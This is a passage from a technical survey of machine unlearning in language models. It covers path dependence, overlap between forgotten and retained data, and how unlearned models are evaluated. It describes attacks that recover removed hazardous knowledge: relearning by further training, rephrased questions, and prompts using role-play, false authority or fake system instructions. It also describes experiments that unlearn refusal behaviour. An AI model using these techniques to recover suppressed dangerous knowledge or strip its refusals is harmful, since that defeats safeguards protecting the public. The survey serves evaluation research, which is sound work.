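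*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's activations, the directions that account for most of the variation between texts, and that further training easily reverses these changes. The paper's own method, Minor Component Unlearning, targets the directions that account for little of the variation. In tests on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the paper reports that less of the removed knowledge returned after further training than with earlier methods, and that the model stayed useful on unrelated tasks.

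The virology results showed that performance on unrelated tasks is easier to preserve than knowledge of harmless topics close to the forget set. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) therefore treats preserving those topics as a separate training goal with its own loss. A developer who does this still has to decide which neighbouring texts are harmless.

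## Why the data to be forgotten do not determine the right change

Careful tuning and better loss functions can reduce the damage that gradient-based unlearning does to other abilities, but they can't supply information that the forget set lacks. The change that would turn a trained model into its retrained reference also depends on the order of the training data and on how closely the retained data resemble the forgotten data. When the goal is to remove a fact, the change needed also depends on what else the model has learned, because the model may be able to infer the fact from the rest.

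### The order of training

A model with two parameters is enough to show path dependence, which means that a result depends on the order of earlier training steps. The model multiplies its two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the products. Both parameters start at zero. Example A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, so the model fits it when w₁ = 1. Example B has the input (1, 1) and the target 0, so the model fits it when w₁ + w₂ = 0. Gradient steps on A change only w₁, and gradient steps on B change both parameters by the same amount.

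Training on A until the error is zero moves the parameters from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Training on B then lowers both by 0.5, which gives (0.5, −0.5). In the opposite order, training on B changes nothing because the starting values already fit it. Training on A then moves the parameters to (1, 0). If A is the forget set, the retrained reference is a model trained on B alone, which stays at (0, 0).

A local method uses only A's gradients, so it can move only w₁. From (1, 0) it can reach (0, 0), but it needs a small push to start because A's gradient is zero at a perfect fit. From (0.5, −0.5) it cannot reach (0, 0), because w₂ stays at −0.5 whatever the step size, the stopping time or the loss on A. The closest it can get is (0, −0.5), where the model predicts −0.5 for B instead of 0.

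Using B as well makes (0, 0) reachable from both models, but by different routes. From (0.5, −0.5), ascent on A has to lower w₁ to −0.5, and training on B then leads to (0, 0). From (1, 0), ascent has to stop at w₁ = 0. Someone who has A, B and the current model but doesn't know the training order cannot tell from the errors on A and B alone where to stop the ascent.

The two orders give different models because each example had one separate stage of training. If training kept alternating between A and B, both orders would end at (1, −1), which fits both examples. A local method couldn't get from there to (0, 0) either, so path dependence is not the only reason such methods can fail.

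Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a more general result for linear regression with more parameters than examples. They train two models on the same two datasets in opposite orders. Each stage minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the parameters that the previous stage produced. Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the same k forget examples with the same step size η. If Δₜ is the difference between their parameters after t steps, and the rows of the matrix X are the forget inputs, then

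Δₜ = (I + (2η/k) XᵀX)ᵗ Δ₀

The targets cancel in the subtraction because they are the same for both models. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that lies along the forget inputs and leaves the rest unchanged, so the two sets of parameters never get closer. In the two-parameter example with η = 0.1, the difference in w₁ grows by 20 percent per step, from 0.5 to about 3.1 after ten steps, while the difference in w₂ stays at 0.5.

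The theorem assumes that the two datasets come from different continuous distributions, that the forget inputs are linearly independent, and that the random test set has at least k examples. Under these assumptions, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions has, from some step onwards, a lower bound that grows exponentially with t. Once the models' predictions are far enough apart, at most one of the models can be close to the retrained reference.

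This result is less useful in practice because it holds only from some step onwards. Developers stop gradient ascent early because long runs ruin a model, and the models may not have diverged by then. The theorem also compares the models after equal numbers of steps, whereas a developer could stop each one at a different time. The two-parameter example shows that a better stopping time does not always help, but it is only one example. The evidence about early steps in real networks comes from experiments.

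### Experiments on Llama and Qwen models

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages that imitate commercial practice. The stages taught the models to follow instructions, answer questions about TOFU's invented authors, solve school mathematics problems and refuse unsafe requests. The forget set was the refusal data, about 4,500 examples. The researchers do not recommend removing refusals and chose them only to study the effect of order. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in a fixed order, so all four versions of each model have the same retrained reference.

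They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO. The table shows how far the average log probability of a refusal fell after one pass of gradient ascent through the forget set. The step size was smaller for the two largest models, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
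| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

For Llama 8B, a fall of 14.85 means a refusal became about 2.8 million times less likely, and a fall of 2.92 means it became about 19 times less likely. In Qwen 14B, refusals became more likely when the refusal stage had come last. With NPO, the falls for Llama 8B varied less but still ranged from 0.68 to 3.45.

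Yu and colleagues call the slow unlearning of recently learned material the recency effect. They report one exception among fifteen combinations of model and method, but their table shows two, both with SimNPO. The two-parameter example suggests a partial explanation. When the model trains on A last, it fits A perfectly, so the gradient for ascent is almost zero. Training on B afterward leaves an error on A, which makes the gradient larger. This can't be the full explanation, because some versions of Llama 1B and 8B diverged during unlearning even though they started with nearly identical predictions on the forgotten and retained prompts.

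The effect on other abilities also varied with the order. After gradient ascent, Qwen 14B's accuracy on the mathematics test fell by 22.5 percentage points when the refusals had come third, and rose by 5.9 points when they had come first. Llama 13B's accuracy rose in all four cases, by 12 to 36 points. Yu and colleagues saw divergence within the first few steps, and it persisted when they changed the learning rate and its schedule. They did not measure which version came closest to the retrained reference, so the experiment does not show how wrong each outcome is.

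A smaller experiment on Llama 3B tested whether unlearning one wording of an answer also suppresses another wording. The researchers took 40 unsafe prompts and gave each two differently phrased compliant answers and one refusal. They trained on the three kinds of answer in all six orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings. In four orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. A developer who tests only the targeted wording would miss this difference between orders.

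Princeton Language and Intelligence, the research group behind the paper, argues in its summary that comparisons between unlearning methods are unfair if they ignore the order of training. A method may look better on one model because of that model's training history.

### The impossibility triangle

Yu and colleagues describe an impossibility triangle. They argue that an unlearning method for a model trained in stages can have at most two of three properties. The first is locality, or using only gradients from the forget set. The second is path independence, or working without knowledge of the training history. The third is retrain equivalence, or bringing the model's predictions within a chosen distance of the retrained reference's.

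The proof covers gradient ascent in linear regression. For neural networks and for NPO, the triangle is a generalisation from the experiments. Not every pair of properties is necessarily achievable. For example, a local method starting from (0.5, −0.5) cannot reach (0, 0), even if the developer knows the exact order of training, because no step on A changes w₂.

The usual response is to give up locality and use the retained data as well. The certified removal method of Guo and colleagues, for example, needs the curvature of the loss on the retained data, so the theorem does not apply to it. But methods typically need more retained data when the original training data is more varied, and for a large language model, processing even a small fraction of the training data takes a lot of computation.

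Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, analyse two methods that train on the retained data. One continues from the current model, and the other rewinds to an earlier state and trains from there. They prove (ε, δ) guarantees for versions of both methods that use random batches, including for non-convex losses. They find that continuing can give tighter guarantees when the loss is strongly convex, while rewinding is more appropriate for other convex losses and for non-convex ones. In the two-parameter example, rewinding to the point before A and then training on B gives the right answer in both orders. If A came last, the model saved before A is already the retrained reference. If A came first, rewinding means restarting training from the beginning.

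The order of steps also matters within unlearning. Suppose A and B are both in the forget set and the parameters are at (0, 1). With gradient ascent on half the squared error and a step size of 1, a step on A followed by one on B gives (−1, 1), while the reverse order gives (1, 2). The results differ because the step on one example changes the model's error on the other, which changes the next gradient.

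Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni (2026), in *Controlling Path Dependence in Gradient Ascent Unlearning through Forget-Set Ordering*, show that this happens in neural networks that classify images and text. With the same number of steps, different orders of the same forget examples gave markedly different balances between forgetting and retained accuracy. Starting with the examples the model was most certain about preserved more accuracy than a random order. *On the Path Dependence of Gradient Ascent-Based Unlearning*, which tests image classifiers, reports similar differences when it sorts examples by uncertainty, loss or gradient size. Random orders gave widely varying results. A good order makes gradient ascent less destructive, but a better balance between forgetting and accuracy does not show that a model is close to its retrained reference.

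### Overlap between forgotten and retained data

Gradient ascent treats the error on the forget set as something to raise while the rest of the model stays the same. This is impossible when the two sets contain much of the same information. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, begin with the clearest case, a forget set chosen at random. The retrained reference has never seen these examples, so they are like any other new data to it. If |F| is the number of forget examples, then

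Pr[accuracy on the forget set differs from accuracy on new data by at least ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

With 1,000 forgotten photographs, the chance that the retrained reference's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new photographs by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3 percent. If the reference classifies about 90 percent of new photographs correctly, it will almost certainly classify about 85 to 95 percent of the forgotten ones correctly. An unlearning method that pushes accuracy on the forget set down to 40 percent has moved the model away from the reference.

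Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also claim that lowering accuracy on a random forget set inevitably harms accuracy on new data. The inequality does not prove this, because it applies to a model that is independent of the forget set, and a model that has just undergone ascent on those examples is not. A network could in principle learn to misclassify those 1,000 photographs and no others. That would still be a failure of unlearning, since the reference classifies most of them correctly.

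Their main theoretical case is a form of logistic regression in which the examples fall into groups that share no input features. Each group then has its own weight w. To get exact solutions, they replace the logistic loss with an exponential one and add a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The best weight for a group satisfies

w eʷ = s/λ

where s is the group's share of the training examples. Gradient difference, with equal weights on its two terms, has a similar solution, but with s equal to the group's share of the retain set minus its share of the forget set.

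Suppose 20 of 100 training examples are in the forget set, and one group has 40 retained examples and 8 forgotten ones. With λ = 0.1, the original model has s = 0.48 and a weight of about 1.30. Retraining raises s to 40/80 = 0.50 and the weight to about 1.33, because the group makes up 48% of the training data but only 40% of the forget set. Gradient difference has s = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, which lowers the weight to about 0.57. The method moves the weight in the wrong direction from the first step, so early stopping can only limit the harm. For this weight, leaving the model unchanged would have been better.

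This cannot happen to every group, because if one group loses less than its share, another loses more. Suppose the other 52 examples form a single group, with 40 retained and 12 forgotten. Retraining should lower its weight slightly. Gradient difference does lower it, but s is now −0.10 and the equation has no solution, so the weight falls without limit. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues could not exactly solve the case of groups with overlapping features, but they found numerically that gradient difference still moves away from the retrained solution over a wide range of overlaps and forget-set sizes.

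Later training on the retained data repairs the damage in this example because the loss is convex, but it may not do so in a neural network. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct a small classifier with 14 training points at four places along a line. From left to right, there are five negative points, four positive, one negative and four positive. The trained model classifies all of them correctly except the single negative point. The forget set is two of the last four positive points. Retraining without them produces the same boundary, which classifies 11 of the 12 remaining points correctly. In gradient difference, ascent on the two forgotten points cancels descent on the two retained points in the same place, so the four points have no net effect. The model then moves to a boundary that classifies the other ten points correctly but misclassifies the two retained ones. This boundary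 is a local minimum of the loss, so further training on the retained data does not move the model away from it.

It is harder to establish whether large networks get stuck in the same way. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines the loss along paths between the parameters of different models. Two models lie in the same basin if the loss stays low along some path between them. Many unlearned models share a basin, but changes in the training procedure can move them into different ones. The paper's tests along straight lines suggest that most approximate methods work by a different mechanism from retraining. This evidence is indirect, because two networks with distant parameters can still produce the same outputs.

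Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, with and without descent on the retained data, using many settings. They compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most runs either changed the model little or broke it. When the forget set contained highly influential photographs, no run showed any sign of unlearning. For one other forget set, some runs brought the outputs closer to those of retrained models without breaking the model. These runs used about 25 percent of the computation of full retraining to remove 0.2 percent of the data.

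Some runs of plain gradient ascent seemed to succeed when the forget set had only ten random photographs. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this success an illusion and attribute it to the missing targets problem, because they could identify the good runs only by comparing them with retrained models. Picking the best of many runs after seeing the results also makes a method look better than it is.

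The harm falls mainly on retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) derives this for linear regression. To a first approximation, gradient ascent on one example adds error to a retained example in proportion to the square of their overlap, where overlap is the sum of the products of their corresponding input features. A retained example with no overlap is therefore unaffected. An average over the whole retain set can hide this harm, as the average MMLU score did with virology. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) gives an exact formula for the gap between an unlearned linear regression and a retrained one. The formula separates the effect of forget-set errors on the forget set's own outputs from their effect on retained examples. For neural networks, the same structure holds only approximately, near the trained parameters.

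### When ascent leaves the trained solution

Overlap can also keep unlearning from starting. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) study gradient difference on random batches, with a weight of 1 − α on the retained term and α on the forget term. They assume that the model fits every training example so well that each example's gradient is zero. Near such a solution, the curvature of the loss determines the gradients. They analyze whether small random deviations from the solution die out or grow.

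The answer depends on a quantity that they call coherence, σ. It is large when the loss curves in the same directions for different examples, both within the two sets and between them. If the retained and forgotten examples are alike in this respect, descent on one set cancels ascent on the other, and the model stays where it is. The parameters are certain to leave the trained solution if

λ_max ≥ √2 σ / (η [(1 − α) n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + α n_r √(n_f/B − 1)])

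Here λ_max is the largest curvature of a weighted mixture of the two sets, n_r and n_f are their sizes, B is the batch size and η is the step size. With 50 examples in each set, α = 0.1, η = 1 and batches of ten, the right-hand side is about 0.014σ. With batches of five it falls to about 0.009σ, so smaller and therefore noisier batches make it easier for the parameters to leave the trained solution. A second theorem shows that when λ_max is below a related value, there are curvatures for which the parameters return to that solution, so the threshold has roughly the right form. In simulations with artificial curvatures, the two thresholds closely followed the actual boundary.

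Chang and Khanna derive from this that memorised examples should be easier to forget. When the examples share a strong signal, their curvatures align and the solution is stable. When the model has memorised the random noise in each example, the curvatures point in different directions. They prove bounds to this effect for a small two-layer network. They also added different amounts of random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, trained a larger network until it fitted them all, and tried to unlearn a tenth of the photographs. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a medium amount and 5.6 with the most. The first two losses had standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.3, so they are too close to distinguish, but the loss with the most noise was clearly higher for most of the run.

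This analysis counts unlearning as successful if the model leaves the trained solution, which is a weak criterion. A rising loss on the forget set shows that the model has moved, but not that it has moved towards the retrained reference. The assumption of a perfect fit also suits small image classifiers better than language models, which rarely predict every word of their training data with certainty. Still, the result is encouraging for requests to remove memorised examples. Removing these should change the model's answers most, and they may also be the easiest to unlearn. The influential photographs that resisted unlearning in *Ascent Fails to Forget* are not a clear counterexample, since an example that affects predictions on many others probably shares features with them.

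### Facts that a model can work out again

When the goal is to remove a fact, even a perfect match with the retrained reference may not be enough. Suppose a developer wants to remove fact C, which follows from facts A and B together. A model that keeps A, B and the ability to reason can still infer C.

The developer could remove A or B as well, but then the model loses a fact it was supposed to keep. Removing the ability to reason would make the model useless. The developer could also try to train the model to reason normally about everything except this pair of facts, but that would be hard because neural networks tend to learn simple general rules. The likely result is either a narrow block that a rephrased question gets around or wider damage to the model's reasoning.

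In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues try to choose the additional facts so that as little as possible is lost. In their example, the target is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the Harry Potter novels. A model can infer this if it knows that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father. It can also infer it from the two corresponding facts about their mother, Molly. The developer therefore has to block both inferences, but removing one fact from each pair is enough.

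The method first prompts the model about people related to the target and searches the model's internal activations for further names. A language model then checks whether each path found really supports the target. The remaining facts form a network, each weighted by the model's confidence in it, and the method selects the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every path. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 for Arthur and Ron, 0.7 for Arthur and Ginny, 0.8 for Molly and Ron, and 0.95 for Molly and Ginny. The method then selects the facts weighted 0.7 and 0.8 for removal, which are that Arthur is Ginny's father and that Molly is Ron's mother.

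Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using 100 target facts from the novels for each model. They compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus all the supporting facts found, and the targets plus only the selected supporting facts. The table gives the results for NPO on a scale from 0 to 1. The first column shows how far unlearning weakened the supporting paths, where a path counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. The second shows the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same. The third shows accuracy on BBH, a reasoning test on which the original models scored 0.90 and 0.81.

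| Model and forget set | Paths weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, targets only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, selected facts | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gemma, all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, selected facts | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

On Qwen, removing only selected facts achieved most of the effect of removing them all, with less damage to nearby knowledge. On Gemma, removing all the supporting facts reduced the reasoning score to zero, although general knowledge barely declined. A perfect forgetting score means little when the reasoning score has fallen to zero. Removing only selected facts avoided this collapse but left many paths intact.

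The first column measures whether the model still knows the supporting facts, and does not directly measure whether it can still infer the target. On Qwen, unlearning the targets alone scored 0.79, even though the supporting facts were not in the forget set. Much of this apparent success is therefore collateral damage, as overlap between the two sets would predict. When Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of additional parameters in Qwen, gradient ascent on the targets alone scored 0.11. Three of the other four methods scored below zero, meaning the model became more confident of the supporting facts.

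The method also has to find the paths. On Gemma, its search found 1,376 valid paths, compared with 2,794 in a reference network built from the text of the novels. On Qwen, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200, possibly because the search missed more paths for the added targets. Wang and colleagues chose the targets with the most supporting paths, so these results are for unusually well-connected facts. The facts about the novels also all come from a known text, whereas nobody has a complete list of the facts from which a model could infer something about chemistry.

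### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The missing premise can also come from the user, because language models can learn from information in a prompt without any change to their parameters. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. A user can then define a tiger as a big, striped cat, perhaps under another name, and the model can reason about tigers again.

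Exact unlearning does not prevent this, because a model that never saw a tiger in training also understands the definition. No unlearning method can remove more than leaving the information out of the training data entirely would. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent forbidden outputs also need to filter prompts and answers. They acknowledge that filters have limits too, since a user can split a forbidden question into harmless parts. A refusal can also help a malicious user by revealing which of several recipes is dangerous.

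The paper contains no experiments, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. Its argument is strongest when the missing information is short and the user already has it. If a model forgets the word "tiger", for example, a user can supply a one-sentence definition. Unlearning does make a task harder when the user needs hundreds of laboratory details that are not in the model and has to find them elsewhere. But a model that reasons better needs less information from the user, so the same unlearning procedure could give weaker protection in a more capable model.

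### Abilities that serve both good and harmful ends

Critics of unlearning extend the argument from facts to abilities, claiming that most dangerous abilities have the same basis as useful ones, so a developer cannot remove one and keep the other. Writing secure code requires understanding how attacks work. Treating patients requires knowledge of the body that could also be used to harm them, and the chemistry behind medicines also explains poisons. An assistant that comforts someone in a crisis needs to understand emotional weaknesses that a manipulator could exploit. Even the ability to follow instructions makes a model more useful to everyone, including people with bad intentions.

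These examples make the claim plausible, but they do not show that the two uses always need the same knowledge. An attack on a particular system may need details that someone defending other systems never uses. Whether removing such details helps depends on how much work it takes to get from the shared knowledge to the harmful result. Removal achieves little if a model can work out the details by reasoning for a minute, but it could be worthwhile if recovering them would take months of laboratory work, even though the underlying biology remains in the model. The results of Li and colleagues fit both views, since their method lowered scores on hazardous questions with little loss of overall performance but also removed harmless introductory virology.

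The objection is much weaker for rare, isolated facts. A private person's telephone number does not follow from other information in the model, so it cannot be inferred again once removed. The same is true of the exact wording of a little-known book, and a small cluster of facts with few connections to the rest can be removed together. Such facts are also likely to be memorised, which, according to Chang and Khanna, makes them easier to remove. Many requests to delete personal data concern facts of this kind, but some concern facts that can be inferred. A person's whereabouts on Thursday, for example, may follow from a party invitation and a friend's address. Isolated facts are also still subject to path dependence. A local method may give different results for a telephone number depending on whether the model learned it in the first or last stage of training.

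## Testing an unlearned model by its answers

Most developers check whether unlearning has worked by asking the model questions and scoring its answers. They can do this without examining the parameters, and they can compare the scores across methods. How informative a score is depends on what they compare it with and how many ways they ask the questions.

### Accuracy on forgotten and retained questions

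The simplest test measures accuracy on the forget set and on material the model should keep. Accuracy on the forget set should match that of a model retrained without that data, which rarely scores zero. On questions about a removed fact, accuracy should match what a model could get by guessing.

Accuracy also counts a refusal, a wrong answer and gibberish equally as forgetting. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed four topics one after another from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After they did this with gradient difference, 84 percent of the model's answers to questions about those topics were gibberish.

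WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, is also an accuracy test, with four possible answers to each question. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4

Zephyr-7B's original score of 42.9 percent on cybersecurity therefore corresponds to knowing about 24 percent of the answers, and a score of 25 percent corresponds to knowing none. But the formula assumes the model picks the right option whenever it knows the answer. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always picks the first letter scores 25 percent however much it knows. So unlearning can lower a score to chance by disrupting how the model chooses a letter, without removing the knowledge.

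Many published unlearned models seem to retain knowledge that their test scores suggest they have lost. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports on work by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They took 23 publicly available unlearned models whose scores on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions had fallen towards chance, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of them, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

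A model with no relevant knowledge would rank the correct answer first about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if correct answers tend to be better written. "Most" is well above a quarter, so knowledge is the more likely explanation. Repeating the measurement on a model that never had the knowledge would settle the question. According to Infobae, the study did not test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack.

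### TOFU and the meaning of a high p-value

TOFU, the test with 200 invented authors, compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference. Removing 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors gives a forget set of 40, 200 or 400 questions.

The comparison uses a number called the truth ratio, which researchers calculate for each question:

truth ratio = (average likelihood of altered, incorrect answers) / (likelihood of a reworded correct answer)

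The truth ratio uses likelihoods adjusted for length, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. If a model gives the correct answer a likelihood of 0.5 and the incorrect ones an average of 0.05, the truth ratio is 0.1. A model trained without any information about the author should have a ratio closer to 1.

"Forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the truth ratios of the two models. The test compares the share of questions with a ratio at or below each value in the two models and takes the largest difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

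A model can score a high forget quality on 40 questions despite differences that a larger test would detect. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a forget quality of 0.919 for NPO on the smallest forget set. With 40 questions, that p-value corresponds to a largest difference of 5 questions, or 12.5 percentage points. A difference of 10 questions gives 0.165, which still passes both common thresholds, 0.05 and 0.1. With 400 questions, a difference of 12.5 points gives a p-value of about 0.004 and fails both.

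The test also compares the two sets of truth ratios without matching them by question. Suppose the ratios on three questions are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 for the retrained model, and 1.4, 0.2 and 0.8 for the unlearned model. The p-value is 1 because the values are the same in a different order. Yet on the second question, the unlearned model gives the correct answer five times the likelihood of the incorrect ones, while the retrained model gives it only 1.25 times. If that question asks for someone's address, the high p-value doesn't show that the address has been removed. The truth ratio is also calculated from the likelihoods of prepared answers, and the model may write something different when asked the question.

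A low p-value can mean either too little forgetting or too much. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) report this p-value, the forget quality, for Llama 3 on the 10 percent forget set. It was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ before unlearning and about 10⁻²² after gradient ascent, so unlearning had moved the model further from the reference. The unlearned model's score on retained abilities was zero.

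For NPO, Lizzo and Heck report a forget quality of 0.029 on that forget set, which is a fail, whereas Gupta and colleagues report 0.942 with a smaller Llama model. The gap suggests that forget quality depends on the model and the tuning as well as the method.

TOFU measures retained abilities with questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. It combines three measures on each group into a harmonic mean, an average that falls to zero if any of the measures does. High scores on two groups therefore can't offset the complete loss of the third.

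### MUSE and verbatim text

Copyright owners may care more about exact wording than about facts. MUSE, a test built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, measures both. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the six properties that MUSE evaluates. Two are whether the model can still answer questions about the removed texts and whether it continues an opening passage from them word for word. The others are privacy leakage, retained usefulness, performance with larger forget sets, and performance after repeated deletion requests.

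Testing for facts and wording separately helps because a model can lose one and keep the other. A model that can paraphrase a chapter accurately but cannot recite it might satisfy a publisher, but it has not forgotten the plot. Both tests still rely on the model's direct response to a question or passage.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given example was in a model's training data. A slight difference in the model's confidence can be enough to tell whether a hospital used a patient's record in training, even if the model doesn't recite the record. To test unlearning, the tester tries to distinguish examples that the model learned and then unlearned from examples it never saw. If unlearning were exact, no test would do better than chance, which is 50 percent accuracy.

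The tests used in practice are imperfect, and a weak one can miss a failure to unlearn, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024). Most earlier work used one decision rule for all examples, such as a cutoff on the model's confidence. Suppose models that never saw a certain clear photograph recognise it with a confidence of 0.9, and models that unlearned it do so with a confidence of 0.5. For a blurred photograph, the figures are reversed. Across the two photographs, unlearned and unseen examples produce the same pair of confidences, so no single cutoff does better than chance, although a separate rule for each photograph would be right every time.

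The tester gets such rules by training many additional models, some that unlearned the example and some that never saw it, and fitting a bell curve to each group's confidences. The tester then predicts that the tested model belongs to the group whose curve makes its confidence more likely. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then unlearned 40 different selections of 200 photographs from each classifier, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method.

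Before unlearning, both kinds of test were more than 85 percent accurate. After unlearning with SCRUB or with a method that pushes many parameters towards zero, the test with separate rules was still more than 70 percent accurate. The single-rule test fell below 60 percent, which made the protection look better than it was. Unlearning also made some forgotten photographs easier to identify.

They also fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on ordinary instructions plus 300 invented examples, including private details and random strings. They then unlearned 100 examples at a time, either by gradient ascent or by further training on the retained examples. With separate rules, accuracy stayed above 80 percent for everything except the random strings. Further training on the retained examples hid the random strings well after two passes, but by the tenth pass their loss had become abnormally high, which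 made them as easy to identify as before unlearning.

Unlearning also affected people who had not asked for deletion. One version of gradient difference made membership easier to detect for nearly 70 percent of the retained photographs in the class the researchers examined. Hayes and colleagues suggest that this happens because many methods train the model further on the retained data, so it fits that data more closely.

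The stronger test requires the training procedure, similar data and enough computing power to train many models, so few outsiders could run it. This makes it less useful for predicting real attacks, but no less useful for measuring how closely a model matches its retrained reference. The test may also miss a difference between the two groups if unlearning produces confidences that do not follow a bell curve.

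Membership tests have since become a standard part of evaluation. One of them, PrivLeak, has an ideal value of zero. Gupta and colleagues found that no method kept it close to zero on all three sizes of forget set. NPO's value went from 29.4 on the smallest set to 7.9 on the largest, and RMU's from −29.9 to 15.2. SimNPO came closest, with values between −8.1 and 4.3. But PrivLeak summarises the forget set in one number, so the value could be near zero even if some individual examples are easy to identify.

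### Reworded questions and neighbouring facts

A developer who trains a model not to answer certain questions may only have taught it to recognise those questions. Peleg and colleagues built a test called SUITE to check for this. It covers 25 facts on each of four topics, including the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Direct questions name the event and ask for a fact about it. Reverse questions give the fact and ask for the event. Indirect questions identify the event by its context instead of its name. Each question has 15 variants, and the researchers count a fact as forgotten only if no variant elicits it.

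They first unlearned the Challenger disaster using only direct questions about it, along with questions on related topics that the model was meant to keep answering. The table shows the percentage of facts about the disaster that the 3-billion-parameter Llama model still revealed, and its accuracy on other facts about the same shuttle, the closest retained topic. The JensUn method trains the model towards a short refusal.

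| Method | Direct questions | Direct and indirect | Reverse | All questions | Closest retained topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 16 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

RMU appeared to remove 24 of the 25 facts when the model was tested with direct questions alone, but none when the other questions were included. It also wiped out the model's knowledge of the shuttle's earlier flights, which should have been kept. When asked a spelling question about the word "Challenger", the RMU model repeated a single word over and over. It did this whenever "Challenger" was capitalized, but not when it was lowercase. This suggests that the model had learned to respond to the name more than to the subject.

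Adding reverse questions and more closely related retained topics to the training data helped every method except RMU. The share of facts that remained recoverable after NPO fell from 96 to 12 percent. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from the choice of training examples. Developers can choose better examples for a public event, but they first have to decide which related facts the model should keep.

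Counting a fact as known if any variant reveals it makes sense when an attacker can keep trying. If each of the 45 variants for one fact independently had a 5 percent chance of revealing it, there would be a 90 percent chance that at least one did. Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. A language model judges the answers, and if it wrongly reported a leak 1 percent of the time, it would count 36 percent of fully forgotten facts as known. Some methods scored zero even on this measure, so the judge seems to make few such errors on refusals.

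### Adversarial questions

In an August 2026 paper, Gupta and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft searched for questions that draw out information a model was meant to forget. They tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, all starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of the methods leave the model's parameters unchanged. One adds examples with wrong answers to the prompt, and the other adds a short learned sequence of numbers to the model's input. Both did poorly on forget quality as the forget set grew. The learned sequence's forget-quality score fell from 0.266 to 0.001, even though the accuracy measure used by the method's developers barely changed.

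The other four methods were NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which lowers the probability of the true answer while raising that of plausible alternatives. Their forget quality on the smallest forget set was between 0.765 and 0.999. The researchers then asked every model the 40 questions in that set, which concern two authors, in eight forms, including role-play, claims of authority, false system instructions, hypothetical framings and text for the model to complete. A second language model wrote these versions and revised them when they failed. A third scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it contained, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

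| Method | Forget quality | Average recovery (%) | Recovery with multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
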